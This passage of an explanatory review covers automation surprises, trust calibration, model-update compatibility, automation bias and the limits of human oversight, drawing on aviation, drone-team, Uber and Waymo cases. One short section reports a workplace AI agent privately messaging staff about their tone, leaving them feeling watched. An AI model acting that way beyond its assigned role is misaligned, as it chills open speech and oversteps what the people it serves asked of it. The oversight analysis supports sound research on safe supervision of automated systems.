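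### What the Dutch pilots reported

De Boer and Dekker tried to decide between the models using the same Dutch questionnaire that de Boer and Hurts had used to estimate how common automation surprises are. The median pilot was 38 years old, had 7,500 flight hours and made 28 flights a month. At that pace, the estimated three surprises a year amount to about one per hundred flights. Most are harmless, and de Boer and Hurts estimated that a pilot has one serious enough to report only once every one to three years.

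Surprises were more common among less experienced pilots, in more complex autopilot modes and during duty periods longer than eight hours. The effect of experience seems to conflict with the study by Mauro and colleagues, in which experienced pilots were no better at explaining what the automation did. Both findings could be right if pilots gradually learn when to expect odd behaviour without learning what causes it.

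To compare the models, de Boer and Dekker derived three predictions from each and checked them against the pilots' accounts of their most recent surprise.

| Question | Complacency model | Sensemaking model | Pilots' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the pilot trust the system less afterwards? | Even one event may reduce trust considerably | Not necessarily | 59% reported no change, 9% a large reduction |
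| Who or what revealed the surprise? | An alert or the other pilot | The pilot, once the mismatch grew large | 89% noticed it themselves, 7% had an alert, 5% heard from the other pilot |
| What caused it? | Too much trust and poor awareness of the situation | Poor knowledge of the automation in that situation | 63% named a system malfunction, 24% a wrong manual input, 19% a lack of system knowledge |

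De Boer and Dekker concluded that the sensemaking model fitted on all three points. The survey is good evidence that surprises are fairly common and mostly harmless, but much weaker evidence about the models.

The question about trust had a six-point scale from "did not change" to "much less trust", so if 59% reported no change, the other 41% lost at least some trust. De Boer and Dekker's statistical test shows only that the answers were not spread evenly over the six points, and neither model predicts an even spread. The 9% supports their case better, because it suggests that large losses of trust are rare, at least by the pilots' own account.

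The 89% of pilots who said they noticed the surprise themselves is largely a result of how the questionnaire was worded. Pilots had to recall a moment when they had wondered aloud what the automation was doing, and people who do that have usually noticed something. A pilot who never noticed a deviation could not report it. No Dutch pilot said that air traffic control had revealed the surprise, whereas in the American reports controllers often noticed a deviation before the crew did. The American sample over-represents such cases, because crews often file a report after a controller has caught a deviation. De Boer and Dekker mention that pilots may also remember events they caught themselves more readily, or take the credit to protect their self-esteem, but call this explanation slightly far-fetched. They also inferred the prediction about alerts and colleagues from Parasuraman and Manzey's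 model, which covers how complacency grows but not who will discover the mismatch.

The percentages De Boer and Dekker published for the causes of surprises are not comparable, because some are shares of the 180 events and others are shares of the 315 causes that pilots ticked. The 63% for malfunctions is a share of the events. The 12% for too much trust (38 cases) and the 8% for poor awareness of the situation (25 cases) are shares of the ticked causes, and would be 21% and 14% as shares of the events. The 19% for lack of knowledge also appears to be a share of the events, since otherwise there would be almost no ticks left for the other options on the list. If so, pilots blamed too much trust slightly more often than lack of knowledge. When they rated how often each factor is involved in surprises generally, lack of knowledge scored slightly higher, at 3.1 compared with 2.9 on a six-point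 scale.

The result on causes therefore depends on de Boer and Dekker treating "system malfunction" as a sign of poor understanding, which assumes that genuine malfunctions are rare. But observers on ordinary airline flights have recorded malfunctions on one flight in five. At 28 flights a month, each pilot would experience about five or six. Many are presumably trivial or have nothing to do with the autopilot, but genuine malfunctions are common enough to account for some of the answers.

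The two models may describe different parts of the same sequence. Complacency mainly explains why a person fails to check, while sensemaking better explains what the person does with a cue and how they recover. The survey gathered almost no evidence about the period before the surprise, when complacency would cause harm. Dekker had also argued since 2004 that terms such as "complacency" blame the operator without explaining anything, so he was not neutral on the question. His objection has some merit, because an investigator can call any missed cue complacency once the outcome is known. Parasuraman and Manzey's claim about competing tasks is more specific, and experimenters can test it by changing how much else the operator has to do.

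### Accidents, incidents and ordinary flights

The figure of one flight in five comes from the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group (2013), which brought together the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), manufacturers, airlines, pilots and researchers. David Woods and Nadine Sarter were members. The group reviewed 26 accidents, 20 major incidents and 734 reports from pilots and controllers, all related to how crews manage an aircraft's flight path. It also had data from trained observers on 9,155 ordinary flights. The table gives the main factors in the accidents.

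| Factor | Share of the 26 accidents |
|---|---|
| Error in manual handling | Over 60% |
| Pilots out of the control loop and unprepared to take over | Over 50% |
| Reliance on automation reduced awareness of the situation | Over 50% |
| Wrong mode selected | 27% |
| Overconfidence in the automation | About 25% |
| Aircraft malfunction | 15% |

Several factors could apply to one accident, and the sample was so small that 27% is only seven accidents. The group chose accidents that involved flight-path management, so the shares do not apply to aviation as a whole. It also relied on the original investigators' conclusions and did not analyse the accidents again. The figures for overconfidence and reduced awareness give some support to Parasuraman and Manzey's model. Rankin and colleagues cite the same report for the finding that insufficient knowledge of the automation was a factor in more than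 a third of accidents and serious incidents, which fits their own model. The records show that both problems occur, but not which one usually comes first.

Manual handling tops the list partly because recovering from a surprise often means taking over. Some of these crews mishandled the aircraft after the autopilot or autothrottle disconnected, sometimes because they had not realised it had. Even a standard manoeuvre such as abandoning an approach can be difficult. On ordinary flights, crews abandoned only 3% of unstable approaches, and 98% of those who did exceeded some limit while doing so, such as the maximum speed for the flaps. Unlike the crew of Flight 1951, nearly all the crews who continued landed safely, which may teach pilots that continuing is the better choice.

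Malfunctions were a factor in 15% of the accidents but in over half of the major incidents, and the working group regards those incidents as cases in which the pilots kept the risk under control. Some of the pilots had no checklist to follow. In 2005, for example, a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 began to use data from an accelerometer that its systems had already flagged as faulty, and the manuals gave the crew no specific guidance for the upset that followed. The group recommended teaching general strategies for malfunctions that no procedure covers.

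The observers' notes also give some idea of how good crews avoid surprises. Problems with modes contributed to more than 40% of the poor or marginal ratings for the use of automation during climb and descent. Crews who called out and cross-checked each mode change, as procedures require, were still sometimes confused. The crews who avoided confusion thought ahead about what a mode would do and briefed each other in more detail than the rules required. Saying aloud what should happen next gives a crew a definite expectation, so a mismatch is easier to spot. However, the observations do not establish that the briefings were the reason these crews did well, since better crews may simply brief more.

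*Human Factors Observations in Flightcrew Response to System Failure Events* (Perez Gago, 2025), a Massachusetts Institute of Technology thesis reissued as a report by Perez Gago and Hansman (2026), examined official investigations worldwide from 2000 to 2024. Crews of newer generations of aircraft responded appropriately to a higher percentage of failures. Responses to hydraulic and electrical failures had improved since a study covering 1990 to 2000, but responses to failures of the autopilot and related systems, and of instruments and navigation, were poor in both periods. Crews also had particular trouble with fuel-system failures.

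Alert messages on the cockpit displays helped with hydraulic and electrical failures, probably because a message such as "low hydraulic pressure" supplies most of the explanation. They made no substantial difference to the other three kinds of failure. When a sensor fails, several systems may go wrong at once, and the crew have to work out which instruments to believe, as the Lion Air pilots did. Perez Gago found that crews had difficulty when signs were subtle or delayed, when failures occurred in combination, and when systems depended on each other in unexpected ways. An alert can therefore help a crew notice a problem they would have missed, but they may still not know what caused it.

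These are correlations, and the events are a selected set because investigators seldom write a full report on a failure that a crew handled easily. Newer aircraft may also have had better-trained crews or easier failures. An "appropriate" response is easier to identify after an investigation than in the cockpit. The contrast between kinds of failure is more convincing than the overall improvement, because it appeared in both periods.

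If explanation is the difficult part, pilots might benefit from practising it. Mohrmann and Field (2026), in *Training sensemaking for the modern flight deck*, tested such training and found that it led pilots to do more to prepare for what might go wrong next. Pilots who performed better tended to gain time before starting to solve the problem, and to spend longer on uncertainties and fallback plans. These links with performance were not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, so whether the training made pilots safer remains uncertain.

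### Recovery in a simulated drone team

Experimenters can give many teams the same failure, which accident investigators cannot do. *Exploratory Team Cognition and Resilience in Human Agent Teaming* (Lematta, 2019) describes one such experiment at Arizona State University, in which 44 students in 22 teams worked with a simulated reconnaissance drone. In each team, one student planned the route as navigator and the other photographed targets. The third teammate, who flew the drone, was a trained researcher in another room, but the students believed the pilot was a computer program. The researcher followed a script and imitated the limits of a real program that the laboratory had developed. The three communicated only by text.

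Each team flew ten 40-minute missions in two sessions held one or two weeks apart. The first mission had no failures. Each later mission had one automation failure and one autonomy failure, at different targets.

| Failure | What happened | How the team could recover |
|---|---|---|
| Automation | The pilot or photographer lost some information from a display | A teammate sends the missing information |
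| Autonomy | The pilot misunderstood all or part of an instruction | Keep sending the information about the target |
| Autonomy | The pilot left a target before the photograph | Tell the pilot to go back |
| Cyber-attack, in the last mission only | The pilot flew towards enemy territory | Contact an intelligence officer outside the team |

The students received no alert explaining a failure, so they had to notice it from a strange reading, a missing value or the drone's behaviour, and then work around it. The pilot made this harder because it never confirmed that it understood a message and did not anticipate what its teammates needed.

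The researchers counted how many failures each team overcame. They also scored efficiency at each target, starting from 1,000 points and deducting one for every second the drone spent near the target and 200 for a missed photograph. A separate mission score accounted for alarms and slow or missing photographs. The researchers then used a statistical procedure to sort the teams into three groups by performance. Lematta left out three teams because of missing data, a measurement error and one extremely low score.

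| Average | Low group (7 teams) | Middle group (7 teams) | High group (5 teams) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures overcome per mission | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Efficiency at targets | 829 | 898 | 904 |
| Mission score | 275 | 303 | 381 |
| New kinds of message per mission | 36 | 22 | 46 |

The groups differ in performance because the procedure used performance to form them. The last row is more informative. Lematta counted a message as new if the team had not sent that content before, or had not sent it between those two people, and excluded the routine exchanges about each target. For example, a navigator might start copying the photographer in on route details meant for the pilot. The high group sent about twice as many new messages as the middle group. This fits what the failures required, because a missing reading can reach a teammate only if somebody sends it through an unusual channel.

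Trying new things was not enough by itself. The low group also sent many new messages, and its total did not differ significantly from the high group's. Lematta suggests that the weaker teams may have experimented at bad moments or about irrelevant matters, while the stronger ones may have waited until a photograph was finished. The middle group sent the fewest new messages but handled targets almost as efficiently as the best teams, perhaps because it concentrated on the routine. Nobody analysed the content or timing of the messages closely enough to test these explanations. With only 19 teams, Lematta also accepted a one-in-ten chance of a false positive instead of the usual one in twenty.

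New messages fell from 43 in the first mission to 26 in the eighth as teams settled into a routine, then rose to 45 in the last, when the cyber-attack occurred. As the ten missions went on, teams overcame more of the display failures but fewer of the pilot's failures, and they did poorly against the cyber-attack. A lost reading is fairly easy to notice, and a teammate can supply it the same way each time. When the pilot misbehaves, its teammates first have to decide whether it has misunderstood them, is following its rules or has come under someone else's control, and the drone's movements may look much the same in each case.

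Earlier experiments in the same simulator suggest that a passive machine can make its human partners passive too. In one that Lematta describes, teams with a synthetic pilot asked for information more often and volunteered it less often than all-human teams. Teams performed best when their way of coordinating varied moderately, and badly when it never changed or kept changing. An experienced human pilot led the most successful teams. Teams with a synthetic pilot and ordinary all-human teams did not differ significantly in overall performance.

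Current AI agents understand and confirm instructions far better than this pilot could, so its specific failures are dated. The experiment is still relevant to agents that misunderstand a task and carry on, because the people around them must notice the error themselves. In the experiment, two people had one pilot to watch and could see within minutes whether the photographs had arrived.

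## What surprise does to trust

After a team recovers from a surprise, its members must decide how much to rely on the machine next time. Lee and See's widely used 2004 definition of trust is the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Trust is calibrated when it matches the system's reliability in the current situation. A pilot with calibrated trust might leave an autopilot alone in cruise but watch it closely after a runway change.

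Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, discuss how people can trust a machine so much that they follow it when it is wrong, or so little that they ignore it when it is right. The second error includes algorithm aversion, in which people reject a program's advice after seeing it make a mistake, even though it does better than they do.

A surprise can correct trust that is too high or too low, or it can cause either error. Someone who believes that a chatbot never invents facts, and then catches it inventing one, should trust it less. But if an autopilot makes a correct turn for a reason the pilot cannot see, the pilot would be wrong to trust it less.

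### How much one failure should count

A simple calculation shows how the same failure can affect two users differently. It is an illustration, not a finding about real people. Suppose a user estimates the chance that a machine's next run will go well, and starts from a uniform prior, which treats every reliability between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After c good runs and f failures, Bayes' theorem gives the estimate:

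(c + 1) / (c + f + 2)

| Good runs so far | Estimate before the failure | Estimate after one failure | Further good runs needed to restore the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.857 | 0.75 | 6 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.981 | 101 |

The newcomer's estimate falls much further than the experienced user's, which hardly moves but takes longer to recover fully because each additional success adds little to a long record.

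The result also depends on what the user counts as a failure. If the newcomer mistakes a correct but unexpected action for a fault, the estimate falls to 0.75 when it should have risen to 0.875.

The formula leaves out blame, severity and explanation. It counts a failure against the machine even if the user caused it, and it treats a misspelt word and a crash alike. A user who learns that a failure came from a sensor that engineers have since replaced could reasonably give it less weight. If a design flaw will cause the same failure whenever certain conditions return, the user should stop relying on the machine in those conditions, which a single number cannot express.

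*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) compared people with a formula of this kind. The study gave 240 people scripted AI answers to problems in grammar, travel planning and image interpretation, with ten trials of each. After every trial, participants learned whether the AI had been right and estimated its future accuracy. Their estimates moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as the formula implied. At that rate, the newcomer in the illustration would end up at about 0.80 instead of 0.75.

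The average combines two kinds of response. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) reanalysed the data and found that 67.3% of the estimates did not change at all after feedback. Those that did change moved on average about 95% as far as the formula implied. The 95% figure covers only the estimates that moved, so it does not show that people reason almost perfectly once they pay attention. An unchanged estimate may reflect rounding or boredom rather than a fixed belief.

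Participants also carried their beliefs from one task to the next. If someone's estimate was 10 points higher at the end of one task, it was typically 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the following one, although the AI's accuracy differed between tasks. A surprising grammar mistake could therefore make people doubt the same system's travel advice.

Slow updating seems to conflict with algorithm aversion, in which a few visible errors reduce trust by more than Bayes' theorem would justify. The two findings may be compatible because estimating a program's accuracy differs from deciding to use it. A person can believe that a program is usually right and still refuse its advice when a mistake would be serious.

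Users made this distinction themselves in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a study of how people react when a language model presents false information as fact. One participant would "never trust ChatGPT" on important questions outside their own knowledge. After experiencing hallucinations, 49% of participants reported unchanged trust, 20% a minor decrease and 31% a significant loss. Some in the last group had apparently not known about hallucinations until the survey showed them an example. One of them started to doubt every answer AI had ever given, which is closer to a fundamental surprise than to one more failure on a long record. Large losses were much rarer among the Dutch airline pilots, most of whom reported no change in trust after an automation surprise.

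### Trust and blame between partners

A surprise gives people a reason to distrust a machine only if they hold the machine responsible, which they do not always do. When a delivery robot in a hospital behaved inexplicably, nurses blamed their co-workers for disturbing it. In a computer game where a person and a program steered a ball together, players blamed the program for losses and took credit for wins. *Blaming yourself, your partner, or an unexpected event* (Hsiung, León and colleagues, 2023) cites both cases as background to an experiment on trust and blame in a physical task.

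Pairs of students who had never met lifted a box from the floor to a table and back four times. The box contained bricks and a cup of water, and the students had to move it quickly without spilling the water. For half of the pairs, a tone sounded for four seconds during the second and fourth lifts, and they had to hold the box still until the tone stopped. Afterwards, the researchers told every pair, regardless of performance, that it had not done well enough to win a $30 gift card, so that participants would have a bad result to blame on someone. The analysis covered 30 people who heard the tone and 25 who did not.

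Among those who heard the tone, average trust in the partner rose from 4.03 to 4.47 on a five-point scale. In the other group it rose from 3.96 to 4.12, not a significant change. According to the abstract, the surprised group trusted their partners more. A direct test of the two groups' final ratings found no significant difference (p = 0.44), but a separate regression analysis did. The experiment is therefore better evidence that this surprise did not damage trust than that the surprise increased it.

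The results on blame are also uncertain. Hsiung and colleagues report that average blame for the partner was 2.77 out of 7 with the tone and 1.76 without it, a significant difference. But each person's score was the average of two questions, and the averages they report for those questions give 2.47 and 2.24 instead. Either way, most people did not think their partner was much to blame. People who blamed their partner more did not trust them significantly less.

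Both partners were human, and neither caused the tone. They faced the interruption together, and each could see the other hold the box still, which may have created some solidarity. The closest equivalent with a machine would be a person and a robot responding to the same outside alarm, so the experiment provides little evidence about a robot that does something unexpected. The surprise was also mild, because the students knew a tone might sound. Of the 24 people with usable answers, 15 reported being surprised by the first tone and seven by the second.

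Even with a shared alarm, people might react differently to a robot partner. *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025) compared all-human teams with teams in which a human expert secretly controlled a supposed AI member. The teams with the supposed AI did worse, especially on difficult tasks. If just believing that a teammate is a machine changes how people work with it, researchers cannot assume that results from human pairs apply to robots.

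### Predictable and unpredictable agents

In *Inferring Trust From Users' Behaviours*, Daronnat, Azzopardi and colleagues (2021) varied a machine's predictability directly. Thirty people played a game in which they defended cities against falling missiles. A software agent helped them aim, but they could take over at any time, and only they could fire. The predictable agents always missed in the same direction, for example above and to the right of the target, while the unpredictable ones missed in random directions. Playing alone, the two reliable agents hit about 70% of the missiles and the two unreliable ones about 30%, so predictability did not make an agent more accurate.

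| Agent | Missiles destroyed | Player's time aiming, per 90-second round | Workload score | Trust (1 to 11) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable, predictable | 82% | 5 seconds | 9.6 | 7.8 |
| Reliable, unpredictable | 72% | 11 seconds | 11.6 | 6.3 |
| Unreliable, predictable | 60% | 24 seconds | 14.6 | 2.2 |
| Unreliable, unpredictable | 58% | 28 seconds | 15.5 | 2.2 |
| Perfect aim | 98% | 1 second | 4.8 | 10.6 |
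| No agent | 64% | 25 seconds | – | – |

With the reliable agents, predictability improved every measure. Players could learn the direction of the error and allow for it. With the unreliable agents, predictability slightly reduced the workload but made no difference to trust, which was already near the bottom of the scale. Players spent about as long aiming as they did without an agent, so they had largely given up on its help. Daronnat and colleagues' general conclusion that people trust predictable agents more therefore applies only to the reliable ones.

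Players may also have trusted the predictable agent more because it helped them win. However, their trust ratings correlated more strongly with how much they had to correct the aim (−0.80) than with how many missiles they destroyed (0.61). This suggests that trust depends on the effort of supervising an agent as well as on the result, although players presumably also corrected an agent more because they distrusted it.

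In this game, the unpredictable agents were unpredictable in their mistakes. There is less evidence on whether a correct but unexpected action lowers trust. The agent with perfect aim can't be used to test this, because its actions were also the easiest to predict. A direct test would need two agents that never make mistakes, only one of which the user can predict.

*Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (2026) offers some indirect evidence from workplaces where an AI agent took part in team chats. The agent could be useful, as when it found an old design document that a colleague needed. But several people were shocked when it messaged them privately about their tone, and one felt a need to be "super positive all the time" to avoid its complaints. Even an accurate message of this kind could make people less willing to speak freely in front of the agent. These accounts do not separate surprise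 at the message from dislike of being watched, which an experiment would have to do.

The same people found it hard to build trust gradually by giving the agent small tasks before larger ones. Its abilities were uneven, so success at one task was a poor predictor of success at the next, and they could not see how it worked.

### When an update changes familiar behaviour

A user's knowledge of when to rely on a machine can become outdated when the developer replaces the model. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) describe a doctor whose AI system predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to hospital. After a year, she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes its mistakes on elderly patients. If she keeps trusting the system on these patients,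 she may make worse decisions about them, even though it is more accurate overall.

Bansal and colleagues tested this with a game in which online workers judged whether objects were defective. An AI called Marvin recommended an answer, at first with 80% accuracy. Players earned 4 cents for accepting a correct recommendation and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They could also have the answer computed, which was always right but earned nothing. Always accepting would earn nothing on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0), so players could make money only by learning which objects Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares.

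Halfway through the 150 rounds, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%. Some players got a compatible update, which introduced no new kinds of mistake. If Marvin had failed on blue squares, for example, it might now fail only on small blue squares. Others got an incompatible update, which moved the mistakes to objects that Marvin had previously judged correctly. The compatible update improved the team's results. With the incompatible update, teams did worse than they would have done with the old, less accurate Marvin, because players had to learn Marvin's weaknesses again.

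The payments explain how large the loss can be. A player who knows the old weaknesses perfectly accepts 80% of the recommendations, all of them correct, and earns an average of 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 cents per object. Suppose that after the update all of Marvin's mistakes, which are now 15% of cases, fall among the objects this player trusts. Until the player notices, 65% of the objects bring 4 cents and 15% cost 16 cents:

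0.65 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 0.2 cents

Average earnings fall by 94% even though Marvin has become more accurate. This is the worst case, and the real players did not all know the old weaknesses perfectly.

To measure the problem, Bansal and colleagues defined a compatibility score:

C = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version got right

A compatibility score of 1 means that the update introduces no new mistakes. In six comparisons of models that predicted reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans, the scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76, even though each new model was better overall. These figures probably exaggerate the problem for ordinary updates, because the old models learned from only 200 examples and the new ones from 5,000. Developers can raise the score by penalizing mistakes during training on cases the old model got right. A small penalty lowers accuracy only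 slightly, but near-complete compatibility can lower it much more.

Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, uses the term "update opacity" for cases where users cannot understand how or why an update changed a system. In one example, a doctor enters the same information for two similar patients, one before an update and one after it, and receives different diagnoses. The newer diagnosis is not necessarily better. The same can happen on a single day to a doctor who works at two hospitals, if each hospital trains its copy of the system on its own patients.

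*Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) examined the chat logs of 246 people who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. By their last sessions with the older model, they were phrasing their requests in nearly constant ways. With GPT-4, their wording varied about as much as a new user's, so they seem to have started exploring again. But these people chose to switch, and users have less reason to start exploring when an update arrives without warning.

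Such changes can also affect people emotionally. A man quoted in *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) had spent months building a romantic companion on GPT-4o. When OpenAI withdrew the model, he described the persona as "lobotomized". His distress was not about accuracy, so a better model might not have relieved it.

Users may also miss a change for the worse because they assume that updates are improvements. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) had 280 people correct a simulated agent that collected coloured balls and avoided lava on a grid. The researchers told everyone that an update could make the agent worse, then updated it after each of five rounds of corrections. One group watched the old and new versions on the board where they had given their corrections. When the update had made the agent worse overall, they chose correctly between them only 42.0% of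 the time. Another group watched the two versions on a board where the versions' scores differed most, and chose correctly 72.7% of the time.

The 42.0% comes from misleading evidence as well as a belief that updates help. An agent can improve on one board and get worse on most others, which people who saw only the first board could not see. Users of real systems often have the same problem because they judge an update by the few tasks they happen to try first.

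### Weak and strong automation bias

A surprise can correct excessive trust only if the person notices it and takes it seriously. Automation bias can prevent either. Jovchevski and colleagues call the bias weak when people follow a machine without checking available evidence against it, and strong when they have seen that evidence and follow the machine anyway. In the weak form, people are not surprised because they never see the conflicting evidence. In the strong form, they may notice the conflict but decide that the machine is right.

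In a 1992 simulator study by Mosier and others, an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots with an engine fire to shut down the engine that was not burning. 75% of the pilots who used it did so, compared with 25% of those who used a traditional checklist. A pilot's bias was strong if he or she had taken in the instrument readings that contradicted the advice, and weak if not. The strong form is clearer in the 2003 Iraq War, when US Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people. The operators followed the system's classification of the aircraft as threats, although they had seen that some of its displays were wrong.

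Researchers attribute automation bias either to saving mental effort or to excessive trust, and the evidence supports each explanation in different conditions. In experiments by Skitka and others, a belief that computers make better decisions strongly predicted mistakes when contradictory information was easy to see, but mattered much less than attention and effort when people had to search for that information. Parasuraman and Manzey had tied complacency to doing several tasks at once, but a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera found automation bias in single tasks too, such as looking for cancer on medical images.

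Operators who follow a machine against their own judgement will usually get better results if the machine is right more often than they are. Jovchevski and colleagues object that operators who defer in this way give up their own judgement, which they have a duty to exercise when the stakes are high. Hatherley raises the more practical problem that a system may be more reliable than doctors across the whole population but less reliable for a particular group of patients, so the overall comparison does not settle which to believe about an individual patient. An operator who overrides the system needs some reason to think the case is unusual, and a surprise can provide one.

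### Repairing trust

Researchers know less about how trust recovers after a surprise than about how it is lost. In the illustration, trust returns only through more good runs, but information about the failure could justify a faster recovery. Solomon and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves, which found that even announcing a model update could help repair trust after failures.

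Such a notice could also restore unwarranted trust in the machine. Users would learn from it that something has changed, but not whether the fault is gone or new ones have appeared, and many would assume the machine has improved. The 100 good runs in the illustration would also have come from the old version, so a careful user would give them less weight after an update, even a successful one.

A team's performance can recover after a surprise without evidence that trust has also recovered. In Bansal and colleagues' game, the teams' results settled again after the disruption as players learned Marvin's new weaknesses. The players got feedback after every object, and each mistake cost them at most 16 cents. A doctor, however, may wait weeks to learn whether a prediction was right, and mistakes made in the meantime can harm patients.

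## What unpredictability does to human oversight

Calibrated trust helps a person decide when to watch a machine closely, but watching does no good unless the person can still change the outcome. A supervisor has to notice that something is wrong, diagnose the cause, decide what to do and redirect the machine. Oversight prevents harm only if all four steps fit into the time available:

time to notice + diagnose + decide + redirect < time until harm

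Unpredictable behaviour can lengthen every step. A supervisor with no firm expectation of a machine's next move takes longer to notice a wrong one, and longer to diagnose it because more explanations are possible. Deciding whether to step in is harder when the supervisor cannot foresee what the machine will do if left alone. A command may also have side effects, as when the captain who adjusted his climb cancelled his altitude limit.

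The machine can also use up the time a human has to intervene. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing her bicycle across the road. An operator sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (Macrae, 2022) gives the timing from the official investigation.

| Time | What happened |
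|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds before impact | The system detected Herzberg, then kept switching between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" |
| 1.5 seconds before | It treated her as a stationary object and slightly changed the car's path |
| 1.2 seconds before | It identified an emergency and began a one-second delay |
| 0.2 seconds before | The delay ended and an alarm sounded |
| 0.7 seconds after | The operator braked |

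Each time Uber's self-driving test car reclassified the pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, it lost the record of her earlier movements, so it could not predict that she would keep crossing. Uber's engineers had programmed the car to delay braking so that it would not stop hard at false alarms, but the operator got no warning during the delay. They had also left emergency braking to the operator once a crash was imminent. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at about 39 miles per hour and was about 3.5 metres from Herzberg, too late for the alarm to be any use. An attentive operator might have seen her without it.

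### Observability and directability

Observability matters most in the early steps of supervision, while the later steps depend more on directability, which is how easily people can change what a machine is doing while it runs. Both depend on whether the supervisor can answer certain questions in time.

| Step | Questions for the supervisor | Property |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | What is the machine doing now? What will it do next? | Observability |
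| Diagnose | What information is it using, and what is it trying to achieve? | Observability |
| Decide | What will happen if I do nothing? What if I step in? | Both |
| Redirect | Which control changes this action? Will it work in time? What else will it change? | Directability |

A machine can let people see what it is doing without letting them direct it, or the reverse. A passenger in a car that displays its planned route but has no brake pedal can see a mistake coming but can't prevent it. If a program has a stop button but no display, its supervisor can stop it but won't know when to. The 737 MAX was poor in both respects. A stop button is also a crude form of directability, because an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air and a car that stops may block an ambulance.

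A better display helps operators notice a problem only if they are looking at it. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review by a US expert committee, describes an "automation conundrum" in which operators of more reliable automation are less likely to have the information they need to take over. They turn their attention to other work, which is often the reason for automating. The committee concludes that transparency helps only once something has drawn a person's attention to the system. A clear display can then speed up diagnosis.

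### Teammates that make no mistakes

Poor observability can hurt a team even when nothing goes wrong. *Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2012) reports a test of this with 24 students at Delft University of Technology. Each student moved one figure through nine rooms on a screen, and a software agent moved another. Together they had to find coloured blocks and deliver them in a set order of colours. The players could not see each other, and each could see only the blocks in its current room.

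The researchers programmed the agent to do its task perfectly. It remembered everything it had seen and searched the way most people did, by going to the nearest room it had not yet checked. It reported only that it had completed a task. Each student played once at each of four levels of autonomy.

| Level | What the student told the agent to do | What the agent decided |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Single actions, such as entering a room or picking up a block | Nothing |
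| 2 | Short sequences, such as going to a room and entering it | Nothing beyond carrying out the sequence |
| 3 | Find or deliver a particular colour | Where to search |
| 4 | Achieve the goal | Everything, including which block to fetch next |

As the agent became more autonomous, students gave it fewer commands and found it less demanding to work with. They also found it harder to know what the agent was doing and what it would do next. Both trends were statistically significant.

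At level 4, the two players got in each other's way. They wasted effort holding blocks of the same colour, which hardly ever happened at the other levels. The agent also blocked the student from entering a room far more often. Players lost ten blocks in the whole experiment by dropping them in the hallway or delivering them in the wrong order. Five losses came at level 4 and three at level 1, and the students caused all of them. Johnson and colleagues attribute the level 1 losses to workload and the level 4 losses to not knowing what the agent was doing.

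The effect on speed is less certain. Average completion time improved with autonomy up to a point and then got worse, but the differences were not significant (p = 0.20). Johnson and colleagues point out that 83% of students were not fastest at level 4, but this adds little because, with four levels, 75% would be expected by chance. The agent spent much less time idle at the higher levels, but the team did about the same amount of work.

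Most students (63%) said the level 3 team had performed best, and only 17% chose level 4. They also preferred to play again with the level 3 agent, which one student described as "automatic, but still have control". At that level, the student controlled the plan and knew which colour the agent was seeking.

The experiment shows that coordination can break down even when both partners act sensibly. It does not show that autonomy itself is harmful, because the level 4 agent both chose its own blocks and did not announce its choice. A message such as "fetching the red block" might have prevented most of the duplicated work, but no version of the agent sent one. Johnson and colleagues left out this kind of support to see what happens when designers neglect it.

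### Many similar machines at once

Level 3 works well for a person with one teammate. Someone responsible for dozens of machines cannot choose every task for each one, so the machines have to run unattended and ask for help only when they need it. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes such an arrangement. In February 2026, about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 self-driving cars, or one for every 43. The assistants answer requests rather than watching the cars continuously, and a car's software can reject their advice.

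One assistant can cover many cars as long as the requests are spread out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant has 40 cars, each car drives for 40 minutes between requests, and an answer takes half a minute. The cars then send about one request a minute, and the assistant can answer two. Now suppose that some shared problem makes each car need help after only 10 minutes of driving. Forty moving cars would send four requests a minute, so a queue forms. A waiting car sends no new requests, so the queue stops growing once about half the cars are standing still. If N is the number of cars per assistant, s the time per answer and T the driving time between requests, each car's wait is about:

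W = N × s − T = 40 × 0.5 − 10 = 10 minutes

None of these cars has a fault, and the assistant works as fast as before.

On December 20, 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes send a remote assistant a request to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day but produced a "concentrated spike" in requests. The assistants fell behind, and some of the waiting cars added to the congestion.

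Waymo (2026) gave more detail in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates its passenger service. Some lights had gone out by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m. requests rose far above normal, and at about 5:55 p.m. the company suspended its service. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. More than 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo says some stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic, but it does not say how many.

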